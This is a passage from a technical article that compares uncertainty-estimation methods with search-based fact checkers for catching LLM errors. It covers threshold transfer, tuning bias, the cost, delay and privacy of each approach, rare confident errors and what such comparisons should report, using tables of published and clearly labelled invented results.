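In Bakman and colleagues' test of how well cut-offs carry over to new questions, 500 labelled answers set the cut-off for each target recall r* (the share of wrong answers to catch), and 1,000 others gave the actual recall r. They averaged the gap over a set R of targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

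$$\text{average recall error}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^*\in R}|r^*-r|$$

The error would reach its maximum, about 0.5, if every cut-off flagged nothing or every cut-off flagged everything. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, averaged over five runs, with cut-offs from three datasets. MARS is a version of token probability that gives more weight to the words that matter most to the answer.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA cut-offs | Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions cut-offs | Llama-3-8B, mathematics cut-offs | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA cut-offs | GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions cut-offs | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics cut-offs |
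|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

P(True)'s error on Llama was 0.255, so a user who wanted to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 55%, or might catch nearly all of them but also flag many right answers. LARS has the best AUROC on TriviaQA for both models, yet its cut-offs for GPT-4o-mini transferred badly. In the reverse test, from trivia to mathematics, its error reached 0.395, even though its training data included both kinds of question.

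Verbalised confidence did poorly on Llama even with cut-offs from the same dataset. A model may repeat the same few round numbers, which leaves few cut-offs to choose from. AUROC shows none of these failures because it does not depend on a cut-off.

Both kinds of detector should also get the same labelled data. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to put their 19 UE scores on a common scale, then averaged the scores. On GPT-4o-mini's answers to TriviaQA, the average had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. On mathematics, it had a ratio of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the best single method. A checker's developers could use the same 100 answers to adjust its prompt.

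Researchers can also make a detector look better by trying many settings and reporting only the best result. Chen and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, the practice of repeating an analysis until it gives a significant result. They propose plotting AUROC against the setting and reporting the area under that curve. Suppose a sampling method has AUROCs of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75 at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The area is 0.73, while the best setting alone gives 0.80.

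At temperature 0, all the samples are the same, so the value is always near 0.50. But nobody has to sample at that temperature, so the curve should cover only settings that someone might use. For a fact checker, researchers could vary the number of search results or the wording of the queries.

### Calls, money, delay and privacy

In August 2026, OpenAI charged developers $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the usual token price for the retrieved text, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. A September copy of the list shows a fixed charge of 8,000 input tokens per search for two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Searching a customer's own files cost $2.50 per 1,000 calls, plus storage.

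These fees add up on long answers. In the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, 50 biographies by Llama-3 8B contained 1,764 claims, or about 35 each. One web search per claim would cost 35 cents per biography in fees alone, and FacTool's two queries per claim would cost 71 cents.

To compare this with sampling, suppose a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. Five samples with 100 input and 20 output tokens each cost 0.09 cents. One search with 8,000 tokens of retrieved text costs 1.8 cents, 20 times as much.

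UE isn't always so cheap. For long answers, the best strategy that Bakman and colleagues tested generates five questions about each claim, has the model answer them, and applies a UE method to each answer. With semantic entropy and five samples per question, this can take 35 calls per claim: five to write the questions, five to answer them and 25 to sample. At the same price per call, those 35 calls cost 0.63 cents, so a search costs only about three times as much.

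CCP needs much less computation because it reuses the probabilities the model computed while generating the text. Fadeeva and colleagues report that it raised the running time from 18.5 to 20.1 seconds, or to 19.1 with a smaller classifier. These times exclude splitting the text into claims, which they did with GPT-4. Fact checkers need that step too, so a comparison should count it for both kinds of detector or for neither.

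Some UE methods also need information that a model's provider may not release. OpenAI's service returned only five of the ten alternatives that CCP normally considers for each word. In a separate test, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02.

Delay depends on which steps have to wait for others. A program can draw five samples at once, but a checker has to write a query, wait for the results and then read them. Researchers should report the slowest cases as well as the typical ones, since one slow website can hold up an answer.

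Web searches can also reveal private information, such as a patient's name and diagnosis. Sampling sends the text only to whoever runs the answering model, who already has it. A checker that searches an organisation's own documents can avoid the problem if its LLM also runs on the organisation's own systems.

### Rare confident errors

Average results can hide confident errors, so Chen and colleagues borrow a stricter test from privacy research. An attack that reliably identifies 0.1% of the people in a model's training data is a serious breach, even if it does no better than guessing on everyone else. They propose fixing the false positive rate at a very low level, for example below 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a detector catches while flagging fewer than one right answer in 1,000.

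This is a good test when false alarms must be rare, but it does not directly measure how well a detector catches confident errors. To keep false alarms so rare, a UE method needs a high cut-off, so it catches only the errors with the highest uncertainty scores. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 wrong answers had zero entropy, the same as the right answers. A cut-off just above zero catches the other 80 with no false alarms but misses those 20.

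A more direct test would be to collect the false answers that a model repeats in, say, ten samples out of ten, and report how many of them each detector catches at the same FPR. Semantic entropy would catch almost none, because it flags answers whose meaning varies between samples, but the test would show whether hidden-state classifiers and fact checkers do better. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar test, which computes AUROC only on answers with low uncertainty. Every detector would need to be scored on the same subset of answers, because different UE methods give different answers high uncertainty.

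Very low FPR limits also require graded scores and a lot of data. A checker that gives only verdicts, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, can reach an FPR of 0.1% only by discarding 99% of its flags at random, which leaves it catching 0.8% of the errors. If a detector raises no false alarms on n right answers, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 right answers, more than most datasets in this field provide. Even a perfect detector would exceed a 0.1% limit if 1% of the answers labelled right were wrong, because flagging them would count as false alarms. A limit of 1% is more practical for now.

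Chen and colleagues also propose comparing detectors through conformal prediction, in which a system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Researchers use labelled questions to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A method that ranks false answers above the right one needs larger sets to reach that rate, so confident errors increase its average set size. If a UE method ranks 2020 fourth among the possible years of Teixeira's citizenship, its set must contain four years to include the right one, while a checker that has found the right page may need only one. The comparison works only if the right answer is among the candidates and the labelled questions resemble the new ones.

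### UE first, then search

An editor can combine the two kinds of detector. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, a system built by Varshney and others in 2023 uses token probabilities to find the most uncertain parts of an answer and checks only those against an outside source. Under the exclusion rule, the first stage counts as uncertainty estimation, but the whole system does not.

An invented example shows what such a system can save. UE uses 1 unit of resources per claim, and a search uses 20. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are false. The system searches the 300 claims that UE rates most uncertain, 70 of which are false. The search catches 90% of the false claims it receives, or 63, using 1,000 + 300 × 20 = 7,000 units in total. Searching every claim would catch 90 false claims and use 20,000 units. If the search also wrongly flags 10% of the true claims it receives, the options compare as follows.

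| Plan | Claims searched | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UE alone, flag 300 | 0 | 70 | 230 | 1,000 |
| Search a random 350 | 350 | about 32 | about 32 | 7,000 |
| UE, then search | 300 | 63 | 23 | 7,000 |
| Search everything | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 20,000 |

With the same 7,000 units, choosing claims by uncertainty catches twice as many errors as choosing them at random. Searching everything catches another 27 errors but uses another 13,000 units, or about 480 per additional error.

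UE alone catches more false claims than UE followed by a search, but it also flags ten times as many true ones. If an editor then spends 30 units of time on each flag, UE alone takes 10,000 units in total and the two-stage system takes 9,580. The search saves little time in that case because the editor can do the same work almost as quickly.

The result also depends on how good the UE method is. If the 300 most uncertain claims include 70 of the 100 false ones, the method has an AUROC of about 0.80, close to semantic entropy's result for Llama-3 8B on TriviaQA. At an AUROC of 0.68, semantic entropy's result on biographies, those 300 claims would include only about 53 false ones, and the search would catch about 47 of them. These estimates assume that the uncertainty scores follow a bell curve.

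The 30 false claims that never reach the search probably include most of the confident errors. The search may also do worse than 90% on the claims it does receive, because a model is often unsure about obscure subjects, which fewer pages cover. Separate results for each stage can't show whether this happens, so researchers have to test the two stages together.

### What to report

A comparison of the two kinds of detector should state:

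- whether it tests how well a signal reads the model or how many errors a system catches;
- which documents each detector had, with results for each detector with and without them;
- whether each output is a verdict or a graded score;
- where the cut-offs came from, how many labelled answers each side used, and which settings the researchers tried;
- how many errors each detector catches at the same false positive rate, including errors that the model makes consistently;
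- the calls, money and delay per claim, and who receives the text;
- the source of the labels, and whether any detector also uses it.

The sample table below uses invented results for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The model repeats 20 of the false claims in all ten samples, and these are the confident errors in the table. All scores are graded, and the cut-offs come from 500 other claims of the same kind. The two-stage system has no AUROC because its AUROC would depend on how it ranks the claims it never searches. With only 100 false claims, a count near 50 has a standard error of about 5.

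| Detector | Documents | AUROC | False claims caught at 1% FPR | False claims caught at 10% FPR | Confident errors caught at 10% FPR | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.80 | 13 | 46 | 0 of 20 | 1,000 |
| Semantic entropy | web extracts | 0.86 | 21 | 60 | 9 of 20 | 21,000 |
| LLM checker | none | 0.78 | 11 | 42 | 5 of 20 | 1,000 |
| LLM checker | web extracts | 0.97 | 59 | 90 | 18 of 20 | 20,000 |
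| Semantic entropy, then LLM checker | web extracts for 300 claims | – | 55 | 69 | 0 of 20 | 7,000 |
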